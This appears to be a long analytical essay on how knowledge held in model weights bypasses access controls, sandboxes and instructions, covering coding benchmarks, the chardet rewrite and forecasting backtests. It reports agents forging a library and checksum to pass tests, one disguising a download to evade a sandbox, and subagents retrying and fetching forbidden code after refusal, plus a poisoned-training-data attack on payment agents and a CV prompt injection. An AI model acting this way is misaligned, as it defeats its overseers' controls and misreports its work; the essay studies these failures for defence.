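Protecting the door code requires this guarantee. In the earlier test, we changed the file but not the model. Now we put the staff memos in a group that visitors may not draw on, replace 4417 with 9052 in every memo, and train the assistant again. The first assistant tells the visitor 4417 and the second says 9052, so the test reveals the leak. The weights are no longer held constant, because they change with the training data.

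An ordinary model fails this test for almost any interesting policy because it ignores a and uses the same weights to answer a visitor and a security guard. Showing by experiment that a model passes would require retraining it on every possible alternative to the restricted documents, which nobody can do, so the guarantee has to come from how the model is built.

The guarantee also applies only to data that somebody has divided into groups. Tiwari and colleagues start with a model already trained on public text, then add a module for each restricted group. The base model is the same for D and D′, so whatever it learned is again a constant. The guarantee would protect the memos in the door example, but if the code had also been on a public web page that the base model memorised, a visitor could still get it. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would mean dividing the pretraining text into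 groups too.

Wutschitz and colleagues define nearly the same property in terms of people instead of groups of documents. For a set of users U, they write D_U for the documents that every one of those users may read. If two datasets have the same D_U, the system must give these users the same outputs with the same probabilities. They then consider two designs that achieve this:

f(x, D, U) = g_θ(D_U)(x), which trains a separate model for each set of users, and

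f(x, D, U) = g_θ(x, D_U), which uses one public model and supplies permitted documents with each request.

The second design moves D_U from the weights to the context, where software can check permissions. If Ann loses access to a document on Tuesday, the system can stop supplying it that day, whereas the first design would need another round of training.

To compare the designs, Wutschitz and colleagues used GPT-3, which was already an old model, to predict the abstracts of scientific articles. They treated each article's authors as the people allowed to read it. The score is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. These are the results for 50 open-access preprints, when the model saw the first tenth of the abstract:

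| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with no private data | 12.4 |
| One model trained on everyone's articles | 14.1 |
| A model for each set of authors | 10.6 |
| Public model with permitted documents supplied | 8.45 |

The last figure makes the design look better than it is, because the permitted documents included the body of the article whose abstract the model was predicting. On the full set of preprints, supplying only the authors' other articles lowered perplexity from 12.6 to 10.6. That is still a clear gain, and it suggests that a company can often keep private documents out of the weights without losing much.

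But θ in the second formula is fixed, and Wutschitz and colleagues had to account for what it might contain. GPT-3's training data could have included preprints up to September 2021, so they kept only articles from after October 2021. With older articles, the model might have reproduced memorised abstracts for authors whose documents the system was supposed to withhold. This would have fully satisfied the formal definition, so keeping such cases out of the results required a date filter and rough knowledge of when GPT-3's training data ended.

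### Untrusted web pages, trusted weights

Labels can track trustworthiness as well as secrecy. Girrens and Wang trace the two uses to older security models, Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity. For integrity, noninterference means that changing the untrusted data should not change the trusted actions.

Costa and colleagues label the results of a public web search as public but untrusted, since anyone can put up a web page. They label the language model as trusted, even though language models learn largely from web pages. The same page can therefore count as untrusted or trusted depending on whether it reached the agent through search or through the model's training.

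An attacker might publish pages giving a false bank account number for a well-known supplier. If an agent finds one of these pages while working on a payment, the runtime labels the number untrusted and the payment tool rejects it. But if a developer's crawler collected the pages a year earlier, the model may have memorised the number. When a user asks the agent to pay the supplier, the model could then write the number into the payment request from memory. The context contains only the user's request, so FIDES labels the call trusted. SPA would also accept it, because the planning model itself wrote the number into the plan.

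None of these researchers tested this attack, and it would not be easy to carry out. Gu and colleagues' models were much worse at recalling facts that few documents contained, so one false page would probably do little. But an attacker could publish hundreds of pages. A mistake that many websites have copied could have the same effect without an attacker.

Security researchers use the term "endorsement" for treating untrusted data as trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes it as allowing this for selected data and a defined purpose. Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit command in their language, so that a reviewer can find every place where an agent's program uses it, and they prove that using this command cannot cause secrets to leak. Labelling a model as trusted amounts to endorsing its entire training set for every purpose, without a command that a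 reviewer could find.

I don't think the designers of these systems had much choice.

If FIDES labelled the weights as untrusted, every reply would be untrusted and the agent could never make a payment or change a password, because in these systems the model decides what the agent does next. Wutschitz and colleagues suggest instead giving each document its own integrity label and letting users specify which documents the system may rely on. A runtime can already do this for documents in the context, but doing it for training documents would again require a model with parts that correspond to its sources.

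### Measuring influence inside the model

The trouble may be that labels are too crude, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes as still open. A tool that measured the actual influences inside the model could do better, and might seem able to find the weights' contribution too.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents the most careful tool of this kind so far, called Geometric Information Flow. Its example is an agent that screens job applicants under company instructions to require five years of experience. One applicant has two, but has hidden an instruction in the CV to recommend them anyway at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the company's criteria and 16 to everything else in the prompt. A policy could then block the recommendation because untrusted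 text had the most influence on it.

To get these numbers, GIF uses the fact that a model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. GIF considers what would happen if somebody added a little random noise, U, to the embeddings of one passage and left the rest of the prompt alone. If the probabilities for the next token, Y, hardly change, the passage has little influence. The exact measure is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is how much an observer who sees Y learns about U. This is too expensive to compute for a large model, so GIF uses an upper bound:

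I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + a term that vanishes faster than τ as τ → 0.

Here τ sets the size of the noise, I on the right is the identity matrix, and the matrix M measures how strongly a small push in each direction moves the next-token probabilities. Štorek and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. In practice they use an estimate of this bound that takes less compute. The guarantee covers only small changes around one prompt, and replacing 4417 with 9052 is not a small change in this sense.

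GIF works well for its purpose. Štorek and colleagues tested how well a ranking of the most influential tokens, combined with the test suites' own record of which tokens were malicious or private, could separate runs that broke a security policy from runs that did not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GIF averaged about 0.87. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, asked to pick out the influential tokens itself, averaged about 0.78 and cost about nine times as much.

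But GIF can score only passages in the prompt. The calculation starts from what Štorek and colleagues call a "fixed-parameter map", a function from embeddings to the model's internal state in which the weights do not change. The 82, 27 and 16 bits divide up the influence of the prompt, and GIF does not measure the influence of what the model learned in training. In the door example, adding noise to the secret file would not affect an assistant that recites the code from memory. GIF would correctly report zero bits from the file even though the visitor received the code.

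One of their experiments shows that the measurement depends little on what a particular model knows. They took runs by GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and computed the influences using another developer's model, which was 200 times smaller. The F1 score of a detector that relied on these influences changed by at most 0.7 points. This is convenient for anyone who wants to monitor a model without access to its weights. The result would be very odd if the aim were to find out what those weights contain, since the smaller model has room for only a small fraction of the same facts.

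Measuring the influence of training data would require varying the training documents instead of the prompt, as in the definition Tiwari and colleagues use. Štorek and colleagues cite methods that estimate this influence, but GIF does not include them, and its proof does not cover them.

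## Coding agents in sealed environments still use remembered code

Knowledge from the weights is easiest to recognise when a model's work contains something its context could not have supplied. Tests of coding agents are a good place to look for this because many take their tasks from public software projects. The projects' developers have already published the solutions, so researchers can compare them with what an agent wrote.

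SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, has 500 such tasks from 12 Python projects. Each begins with a problem that somebody reported on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and that the project's developers later fixed. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix that passes tests it never sees.

### A parameter that the task never mentioned

The tests for one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, require a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly ask for. An engineer working from the description could write a good fix and still fail the tests because it didn't use that name.

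GPT-5.2 solved the task. In its written reasoning, the model recalled an "edit_only" parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", considered that its copy of the code might be older, and then wrote the parameter into its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a February audit, traces this to knowledge of Django's release notes, which list the changes in each version. Django did add the parameter in version 4.1. The model's uncertainty also suggests memory, since reading the release notes would have given it the exact version. If the name came from memory, no restriction on files or connections would have withheld it from the agent.

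This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Gaps of this kind turned out to be common among the harder tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests, for example, imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. (The review covered tasks that o3 found difficult, so the share for all 500 is probably lower.)

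Remembering the original fix gives an advantage on such tasks that has nothing to do with skill. OpenAI reports evidence that models therefore do better on problems they saw in training, but does not publish the size of the effect.

### Getting models to recite the fixes

To find out how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. Newer models have since overtaken all three. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, original fix and tests. It could spend up to 15 turns on a task, rewording its questions, changing the other model's standing instructions, or writing the first words of the reply for the other model to continue.

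After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the reply contained. When a reply looked like strong evidence of memorisation, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI's staff then read the strongest examples.

All three models could reproduce parts of the original fix or the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini described a fault in Django's username check and gave the corrected pattern, with the right file and line numbers.

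GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of a sentence from the description of another Django task. It produced the two central lines of the fix, which make a login function stop if the username or password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the lines before the point where the function looks for a username under other labels. There they would lock out users of sites that log people in by email address.

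In the example from Astropy, a library for astronomers, Claude named the right file and function, then quoted a comment and the code beneath it. The fix had deleted those lines, so they were in the old version of the project, which every agent receives. The quotation is good evidence that Claude had memorised Astropy, but weaker evidence that it had memorised the solution.

These are the most striking examples, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite. Repeated questioning shows only that the weights contain the answer, which an agent doing ordinary work might never use. Still, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases and no model recited a complete fix.

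### Blocking the internet separates lookup from everything else

SWE-bench Pro had a different leak. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the published fix from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Most of the other 114 solutions presumably depended on looking up the answer. For the 237, the model might have worked out the fix or remembered it, and blocking GitHub doesn't distinguish the two.

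The revised test, released in October, has 642 tasks and much stricter isolation. While an agent works, its sandbox can contact only the server that runs the model. The project's stored history no longer includes the fix. When the agent finishes, the runtime copies its changes into a fresh sandbox and runs the tests there.

Dan and colleagues added the last step because some agents that couldn't download a software library forged one. Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling each made up a version of a library and the checksum meant to prove it was genuine. Their work passed the tests in the original sandbox but failed in the clean one. In another run, Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to the model's own server, and the sandbox blocked it.

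The isolation controlled authority very well. But the fixes were public before developers trained the models, and Dan and colleagues state that the protocol "stops retrieval at test time, not memorization during training". Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the isolation provides no way to tell how many of those solutions the model partly remembered.

Their repairs to the task descriptions offer some evidence that agents were not using remembered code. One task asks the agent to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", while agents following the description reported "Sample.app" and failed. The published fix removed ".app", so an agent that remembered the fix could have passed, but none did. Once the description specified the required name format, all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

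Of 27 descriptions that Dan and colleagues repaired, 18 belonged to tasks that every earlier agent had failed, and every leading system now solves 15 of those. Unlike in the Django case, the models didn't remember enough of these fixes to fill the gaps in the original descriptions. But the reviewers found some of the tasks by looking at failed runs, so they were less likely to notice a faulty description if a model's memory had made up for it.

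### Does a memorised project help?

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured both memorisation and its effect. Their test, BOBA-Bench, which appeared in November, gives an agent a chain of 20 requests, each building on the code the agent left after the previous one. The test has 280 chains from 140 Python projects.

The agents work in a sandbox with no network, but traces of later versions can remain inside it. Git, the program that stores a project's history, can keep data from later versions even after somebody deletes them. An installed package may also carry the version number of a release made after the starting point. Cuadron and Gupta therefore rebuilt each project's history from scratch with nothing later than the starting point. They also reset the version numbers and removed caches, credentials and stray copies of later code, then confirmed the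 result with scripts and a separate checklist. They write that these steps "do not erase code learned before evaluation".

Choosing recent code could not solve the problem either, because only one of the 4,404 distinct requests is newer than the earliest training cutoff available for comparison, and none is newer than the other cutoffs.

So they tested recall directly. They took blocks of changed code from the developers' own fixes, gave a model the first 40% of a block, and asked it to write the rest. A continuation counted as near-verbatim if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for similarity. They did the same with other old code from the same projects. They then compared how often each model completed chains from projects it could recite and from projects it could not.

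| Model | Benchmark code continued near-verbatim | Other old code continued near-verbatim | Extra chains completed on memorised projects, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.2% | 13.8% | −4.6 (−17.6 to +7.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.1% | 14.5% | −7.2 (−24.4 to +10.5) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 8.7% | +8.9 (−4.6 to +21.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 3.2% | +10.6 (−7.3 to +28.4) |
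| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.7% | Too few memorised projects |
| Kimi K3 | 0.7% | 0.9% | Too few memorised projects |

Opus 5.5 continued 78 of 407 blocks near-verbatim, 27 of them exactly. The figure for Opus 5 excludes the third of requests in which it refused to reproduce source code. The other models that Cuadron and Gupta tested, from OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, scored between 0 and 1.5%. These models scored about the same on code newer than their training data, so their low scores may reflect predictable code more than memory.

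When Cuadron and Gupta matched the samples project by project, no model recalled the benchmark's code reliably better than other code of the same age. The Claude models seem to have learned the projects in general.

The last column shows no reliable benefit from this. Two models did slightly better on the projects they had memorised and two did slightly worse, and all four intervals include zero. The agents' solutions did not closely follow the memorised text either. For the 27 blocks that Opus 5.5 could recite exactly, its solution to the same request contained on average only a fifth of the lines. In all ten models ranked, the solutions most similar to the developers' code passed about as often as the least similar ones.

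The intervals are too wide to rule out an effect, as Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge. For Opus 5, a benefit of 20 points would still fit the data. Memory also has less to contribute in their test than in the Django task, because the description of each request names every function that the tests call. A model should therefore not have to supply a missing detail like "edit_only". A remembered fix may also fit badly once an agent has implemented several requests on top of its own earlier code.

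### Rewriting chardet from an empty folder

Remembered code in a benchmark may make the score misleading, and in a product it can also raise a question of ownership. Chardet, a Python library with more than 130 million downloads a month, guesses which character encoding a text uses so that programs can read accented letters or Chinese characters correctly. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by translating code from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. He released it under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms.

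That licence kept chardet out of Python's standard library. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained the project since 2012, wanted to change its licence and fix its slow design. In late February 2026, he had Anthropic's Claude write a replacement from scratch, which took five days. The new version ran 41 times as fast, and he released it at the start of March under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

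Blanchard began with an empty repository. He told Claude not to look at the existing chardet code or use any code licensed under the LGPL or GPL. He approved only git commands in advance.

On the first day, a subagent (a helper that Claude starts for part of a job) tried to list all the files in Blanchard's copy of the old project. He refused permission and interrupted the run. The subagent tried again with a different command, and he refused that too. The attempts stopped after he moved the new project to a folder away from the old project.

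Claude did read some of the old code later. Blanchard went through the session transcripts and published every instance:

| Date | What Claude read | Who chose it | What Claude took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | A list of encodings | Blanchard | Which historical era each encoding belongs to |
| 25 February | A training script and a list of languages | Blanchard | Links between languages and encodings, and character substitutions |
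| 26 February | The opening file of two old releases | Claude, for a speed comparison Blanchard requested | Names and types of parameters |
| 27 February | The opening file and the main detector file | Subagents, without being asked | A numerical threshold, a table of encoding names, and details of the public functions |

The last case worried Blanchard most. The subagents fetched all 567 lines of the detector file from GitHub, which moving a folder on his own computer couldn't prevent. He had written 510 of the lines himself, but the file followed a design from Mozilla. Claude had finished and saved the new detection engine two days earlier, so reading the file can't have shaped the engine's first version, though it could have influenced later changes.

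An ordinary sandbox without internet access would have prevented this. In his first public defence of the rewrite, Blanchard nevertheless said the work started "with no access to the old source tree". Simon Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, quickly noticed that the published plan had Claude consult the old list of encodings.

### Claude's memory of the old design

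A sandbox would not have removed the information about chardet already in Claude's weights. To see how much was there, Blanchard asked Claude to describe chardet's architecture in as much detail as it could, without web searches or outside commands.

The old library runs many detectors, called probers, over the same text. Some use a state machine, which reads the bytes one by one and rejects any sequence the encoding does not allow. Several encodings often pass this check, and the library chooses among them by comparing character frequencies with those of real languages.

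Claude described all of this from memory. It explained that each state machine needs two tables, one that sorts the 256 byte values into classes and another that gives the next state for every combination of state and class. It then traced a pair of bytes through the machines for three encodings and explained how to use the frequency tables to choose between the two encodings still possible.

Blanchard checked the description against the source and found several errors. Claude got some of the relationships between probers wrong, left out at least three probers, and gave the wrong formula for confidence in one common encoding. It also made up sensible names, ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE, for states that the real program identifies only by number.

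Claude had therefore learned the design well without keeping a reliable copy of the text. Blanchard assumes that Claude trained on chardet's source code. Willison considered this very likely but impossible to confirm from outside. Part of Claude's description could have come from documentation and discussions of chardet, but this matters little for a rewrite because the knowledge was in the weights either way.

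Blanchard distinguishes this knowledge from code in the "active context", which he considers the greater risk because the model can copy it word for word. He is right about copying text, but his experiment suggests that models retain a design from training much better than exact wording, and someone starting a rewrite would find the design most useful.

### What the similarity scores can settle

Two days after the release, Pilgrim objected publicly for the first time in years. He argued that the maintainers had no right to change the licence because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

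Blanchard conceded that he had worked on the old code for more than a decade, and that nobody had separated the people who knew it from whoever wrote the new version. But he called such separation "a means to an end, not the end itself". He argued that its purpose is to produce independent code, and that he could show independence by measuring the result.

His main measurement came from JPlag, a tool that universities use to detect plagiarism. It ignores formatting and variable names, so renaming variables does not hide copying. Most pairs of consecutive older releases were between 81% and 99% similar. For versions 6 and 7, the average similarity was 0.04% and the maximum was 1.30%. The maximum is the better guide because the average falls sharply when one program is much larger than the other, as version 6 was. JPlag found three matching passages, all routine code such as import statements.

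A second tool, Copydetect, compared the programs file by file. Its highest score, 59%, was for a three-line file that starts the program. Blanchard also searched version 7 for lines that git attributes to Pilgrim and found none, while version 6 still had 1,207.

Copydetect also found a smaller match, with 10% similarity between the old main detector file and its replacement, including a table of equivalent encoding names. This overlap probably came through the context, where a stricter sandbox could have stopped it. The subagents read the old file on 27 February, and Blanchard's log lists a table of encoding names among the things they extracted. He says, however, that anyone could arrive at this table independently because it records facts about encodings.

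The similarity scores make it very unlikely that Claude reproduced the old code on any scale, but it could still have relied on that code. Jonathan Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, gives the example of a model translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. The similarity score would be low, yet most people would agree that the translation derived from the original.

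Blanchard's best answer is that the design changed too. The old version ran dozens of probers side by side, each keeping its own running score. The new one passes the text through 12 stages, each of which settles the answer or narrows the candidates. He also found that detectors by Google, IBM and a Firefox developer rely on much the same basic techniques, so Claude did not need chardet's code to arrive at them.

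This is convincing evidence that version 7 is a different program, but it doesn't rule out that Claude's knowledge of the old one influenced it. For instance, knowing which encodings are easy to confuse could help a programmer write a better detector even if no lines match.

For copyright, that kind of help may not matter. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring version 7 to use that licence, since nobody had identified protected material that survived from earlier versions (his comment is reproduced by Willison). The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this analysis is probably right. Blanchard has since moved the library to an even more permissive licence, and he notes that no court has yet ruled on a rewrite done with AI.

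### Why clean rooms use people who have never seen the code

The separation Pilgrim had in mind is called a clean room, and the best-known example is Compaq's copy of the IBM PC in 1982. To run the same software as IBM's machine, Compaq needed its own version of the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer and operates its hardware. IBM had printed its BIOS code in a manual that anyone could buy.

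In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion recalls lawyers warning that a person who had merely glanced at IBM's code could taint the project. So one programmer read the code and wrote a description of what it did, and a second programmer, who had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the description alone. Phoenix Technologies later did the same for a BIOS that it sold to other manufacturers. According to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*, Phoenix's engineers were "contaminated" or "clean" depending on whether they had read IBM's listings.

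Wine, a free program that runs Windows software on other systems, applies the rule to volunteers. In 2007 one of them asked whether somebody who had seen Windows source code could contribute if he promised not to copy or consult it. Alexandre Julliard (2007), in *Legal issues for contribution code into Wine*, said no, because the project could not take the risk. Wine has no way to check what a contributor remembers or to make him forget it, so the rule excludes even people who might never reproduce the code.

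The rule also depends on the licence. Austin (2022) quotes Wine's later guidelines, which tell contributors to avoid Microsoft's source code even when Microsoft has made it public, except for code under the MIT licence, which Wine may copy.

Blanchard modelled his process on a clean room. He would write the description and Claude would work from it, which he hoped would keep his own habits out of the new code. Meeker likewise suggests that AI can help by acting as a neutral party between the two roles. But Claude could describe chardet's state machines from memory, so by Compaq's standard it was contaminated before the project began. Starting a new session or adding a subagent doesn't help, because each starts with an empty context but the same weights. The instruction to avoid the old code relied on much the same promise that Wine refuses to accept from people.

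The revised SWE-bench Pro shows how much easier this is with humans. After an engineer corrected a task description, Dan and colleagues gave the corrected description to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the published fix. They kept the correction only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests, which showed that the description was sufficient. A model might have passed by remembering the answer, even if the description was insufficient.

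A programmer who has never seen the original code can also help show whether a resemblance is evidence of copying. When Intel accused the Japanese company NEC of copying a processor's internal code, NEC hired an outside programmer and gave him only the specifications. His code still resembled Intel's in places, and the judge concluded that compatibility had forced some of the similarities. A comparable test for chardet would require training a model without the old library, giving it Blanchard's requirements, and comparing its program with Claude's.

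## Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Forecasting is a better test than the chardet rewrite of whether a model can ignore what it knows when told to. A model's training text ends at a roughly known date, its knowledge cutoff. Researchers can ask a model about events before and after that date, or ask two models the same question when only one could have read the outcome.

The surest way to test a forecasting model is to wait for the events it predicts, which can take years. Most researchers therefore run a backtest, in which the model predicts past events as if they had not happened yet. Economists, for example, give a model ten years of old headlines and compare its predictions with later share prices. If the training text covered those years, the model's weights may already contain the answers. Economists call the resulting error lookahead bias.

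Keeping later information out of a model's context is easier than keeping it out of the weights. In *OracleProto* (2026), a filter removed search results with information from after a chosen date, and a check of 10,000 results that passed found later facts in 1.37%. But the weights can also hold later information from the training text. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a company announcing a loan. The training text contains both the announcement and later articles reporting that the share price jumped, so the model learns the two together. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), models that received only the question, with no documents or search, still did better on questions from before their cutoffs.

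The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. If this worked, any past event could serve as a test question.

### Simulated and true ignorance

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes simulated ignorance from true ignorance. In simulated ignorance, the model has probably learned the outcome of an event but has instructions to ignore it. In true ignorance, the event happened after the training text ended, so the weights cannot contain the outcome.

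Nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, answered 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their knowledge cutoffs ranged from April 2024 to January 2025. The answers to 201 questions came out before the earliest cutoff, and the other 276 came out after the latest. Each model answered with and without an instruction to use no information from after 1 January 2023, and with and without a request to reason step by step.

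The measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. The instruction lowered their scores on those questions, as it should, but closed only 48% of the gap, which is the main result. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

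Sometimes the failure was obvious. One question asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash had been told to ignore anything after the start of that year, but it answered 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the written reasoning for information from after the date. It rated more than 98% of the reasoning clean, and human reviewers agreed with it on 94% of a small sample. The three models trained to reason at length had slightly cleaner reasoning than the other six but a larger gap between earlier and later questions. Their gap was 0.086, against 0.064 for the others, when the models answered directly, and 0.097 against 0.067 when they reasoned first. Li and colleagues think that training for correct answers teaches a model to build a plausible argument for an outcome it remembers. They did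 not test this explanation, and three models are too few to say much about other reasoning models.

A forecast can benefit from memory without any visible sign of it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work out how little memory is needed. Let b be the Brier score of an honest forecast, and let w be how far a memory moves that forecast towards the true outcome, from 0 for no effect to 1 for perfect recall. The score then improves by

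b × w(2 − w).

Suppose the honest forecast is 40% and the event happened, so the forecast's score, b, is 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. That drop is three quarters of the benefit of perfect recall, and 70% looks like an ordinary forecast.

### Were the later questions simply harder?

The 52% figure compares different questions, and the later ones might have been harder for anyone. To check, Li and colleagues looked at what human forecasters on Metaculus predicted in the first two weeks of each question. Their average scores were 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, which is almost no difference. The models' averages were 0.11 and 0.24. (Li and colleagues present these as scores under the instruction, but the gap of 0.13 is far bigger than the gaps they report for instructed models, so it probably comes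 from the runs without it.)

The human scores don't fully answer the objection, because people forecasting in 2025 had read the news from 2025. A model that perfectly obeyed the instruction would know nothing about events after the start of 2023, so it would be forecasting at most 15 months ahead for the earlier questions and at least two years ahead for the later ones. It would probably do worse on the later questions too, so some of the 52% may not be due to disobedience.

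A better check asks two models the same questions. Li and colleagues used questions whose answers became known in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before the cutoff they report for DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Brier score, late-2024 questions | Brier score, questions neither model could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2024 or January 2025 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

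The questions' dates can't make them harder for one model than for the other. DeepSeek did slightly worse when neither model could know the answer, so it was not the better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also got sharply worse at its own cutoff rather than at a shared date.

Fresher background knowledge can still skew this comparison, as Zhang and Stadie's work shows. A model whose training text runs to December has read more about October and November, which helps it forecast a December event even if it never read the outcome. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the older questions. Zhang and Stadie also prove that one can't distinguish remembered answers from fresher background knowledge using only a model's forecasts and the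 outcomes.

This is a serious problem for measuring how many outcomes DeepSeek remembered, but it hardly matters for judging the instruction. If both models had ignored everything after January 2023, their different cutoffs would have made no difference, because the instruction ruled out background from November 2024 as well as the outcome.

Comparing only two models is still a weakness, because they can differ in other ways. These two come from different companies, and GPT-5.1 is a reasoning model while Li and colleagues class DeepSeek-V3.2 as a standard one. Li and colleagues also don't report the number of late-2024 questions or the uncertainty in the two scores. The choice of comparison model can also determine the result. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-5 as the control for a Qwen model, they found no significant leakage, but with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker control, the estimate rose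 to 0.055. Li and colleagues had nine models with cutoffs on both sides of late 2024, and comparing all of them would have been far more convincing. The check makes it unlikely that question difficulty explains the whole gap, but 0.068 is not a reliable estimate of how much memory helped.

Zhang and Stadie ran a cleaner comparison. They gave two copies of one Qwen model the same further training, except that one copy's training included news-style documents stating the outcomes of forecasting questions, while the other copy's versions had the outcomes removed. With one document per question, the first copy's Brier score improved by about 0.01 relative to the second's, and with 64 it improved by 0.063. Both copies had the same background knowledge, so this difference measures the value of having read the answer.

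The results for commercial models are less dramatic. Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five other models that had looked suspicious, but those tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1, which is around the size of the gaps that Li and colleagues report.

### Better instructions

Li and colleagues used one form of instruction, and another might work better. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for this. Its prompt tells the model to restate its cutoff in a sentence, then list relevant facts with their dates, and only then answer.

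They tested it on 900 historical events since 1201, asking whether an event of a given name had ever occurred. The correct answer is no when the cutoff is before the event. Llama 3.3 answered correctly 72.0% of the time with a plain instruction and 89.5% with the longer prompt. On multiple-choice questions about how things would have gone without some later event, GPT-4o improved from 50.5% to 66.4%. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut its score to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the facts it was supposed to avoid.

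These gains are large, but they mostly concern what the model outputs. To correctly deny a battle because it falls after the cutoff, a model needs the battle's date. The test rewards it for using that date to choose the right answer, which is different from forecasting as if it didn't have the date.

Confusion about dates explains some failures. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 to put historical events in order after confirming that it knew the year of each one. It ordered every event correctly in 45% of the lists of five and in none of the lists of twenty. GPT-5 made no ordering mistakes when it had enough time to reason. Newer models can therefore work out which events came before a date, but their weights still contain information about later events.

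Many forecasting researchers now avoid the problem by using only questions from after a model's cutoff, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does and as Li and colleagues recommend. This approach leaves the fewest questions for the newest models, and it is useless to an economist who needs ten years of share prices.

### Models that stop at a date

The other way to make a model truly ignorant is to train it only on text from before the date. This filters the training data by time, whereas a developer worried about dangerous knowledge would filter it by subject.

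For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models this way, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They trained each model, which has 1.3 billion weights, from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text, and selected pages by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 might date from the 1990s, which does no harm, but it can't report events from 2016.

Teaching these models to follow instructions was harder, because the usual training examples come from recent people and models. A sample answer about business could mention a company that didn't exist yet. Yan and colleagues had a modern model turn documents from each year into questions and answers, using only content from the source document and a fixed list of connecting words. A script discarded any pair that broke this rule.

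To check the cutoffs, they measured how well each model predicted company headlines from different years. The 2020 model's predictions became steadily worse for headlines after 2020, and the other models showed the same pattern after their own cutoffs. But a model that lacks knowledge of something doesn't necessarily say so. When asked about Claude Code, which was released in February 2025, the 2024 model made up an answer.

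In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built two earlier families, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with a model for every year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoBERT turns text into numbers for another program to use, and ChronoGPT generates text. They trained a first model on text from before 2000, then continued training it on one year's text at a time, saving a copy after each year.

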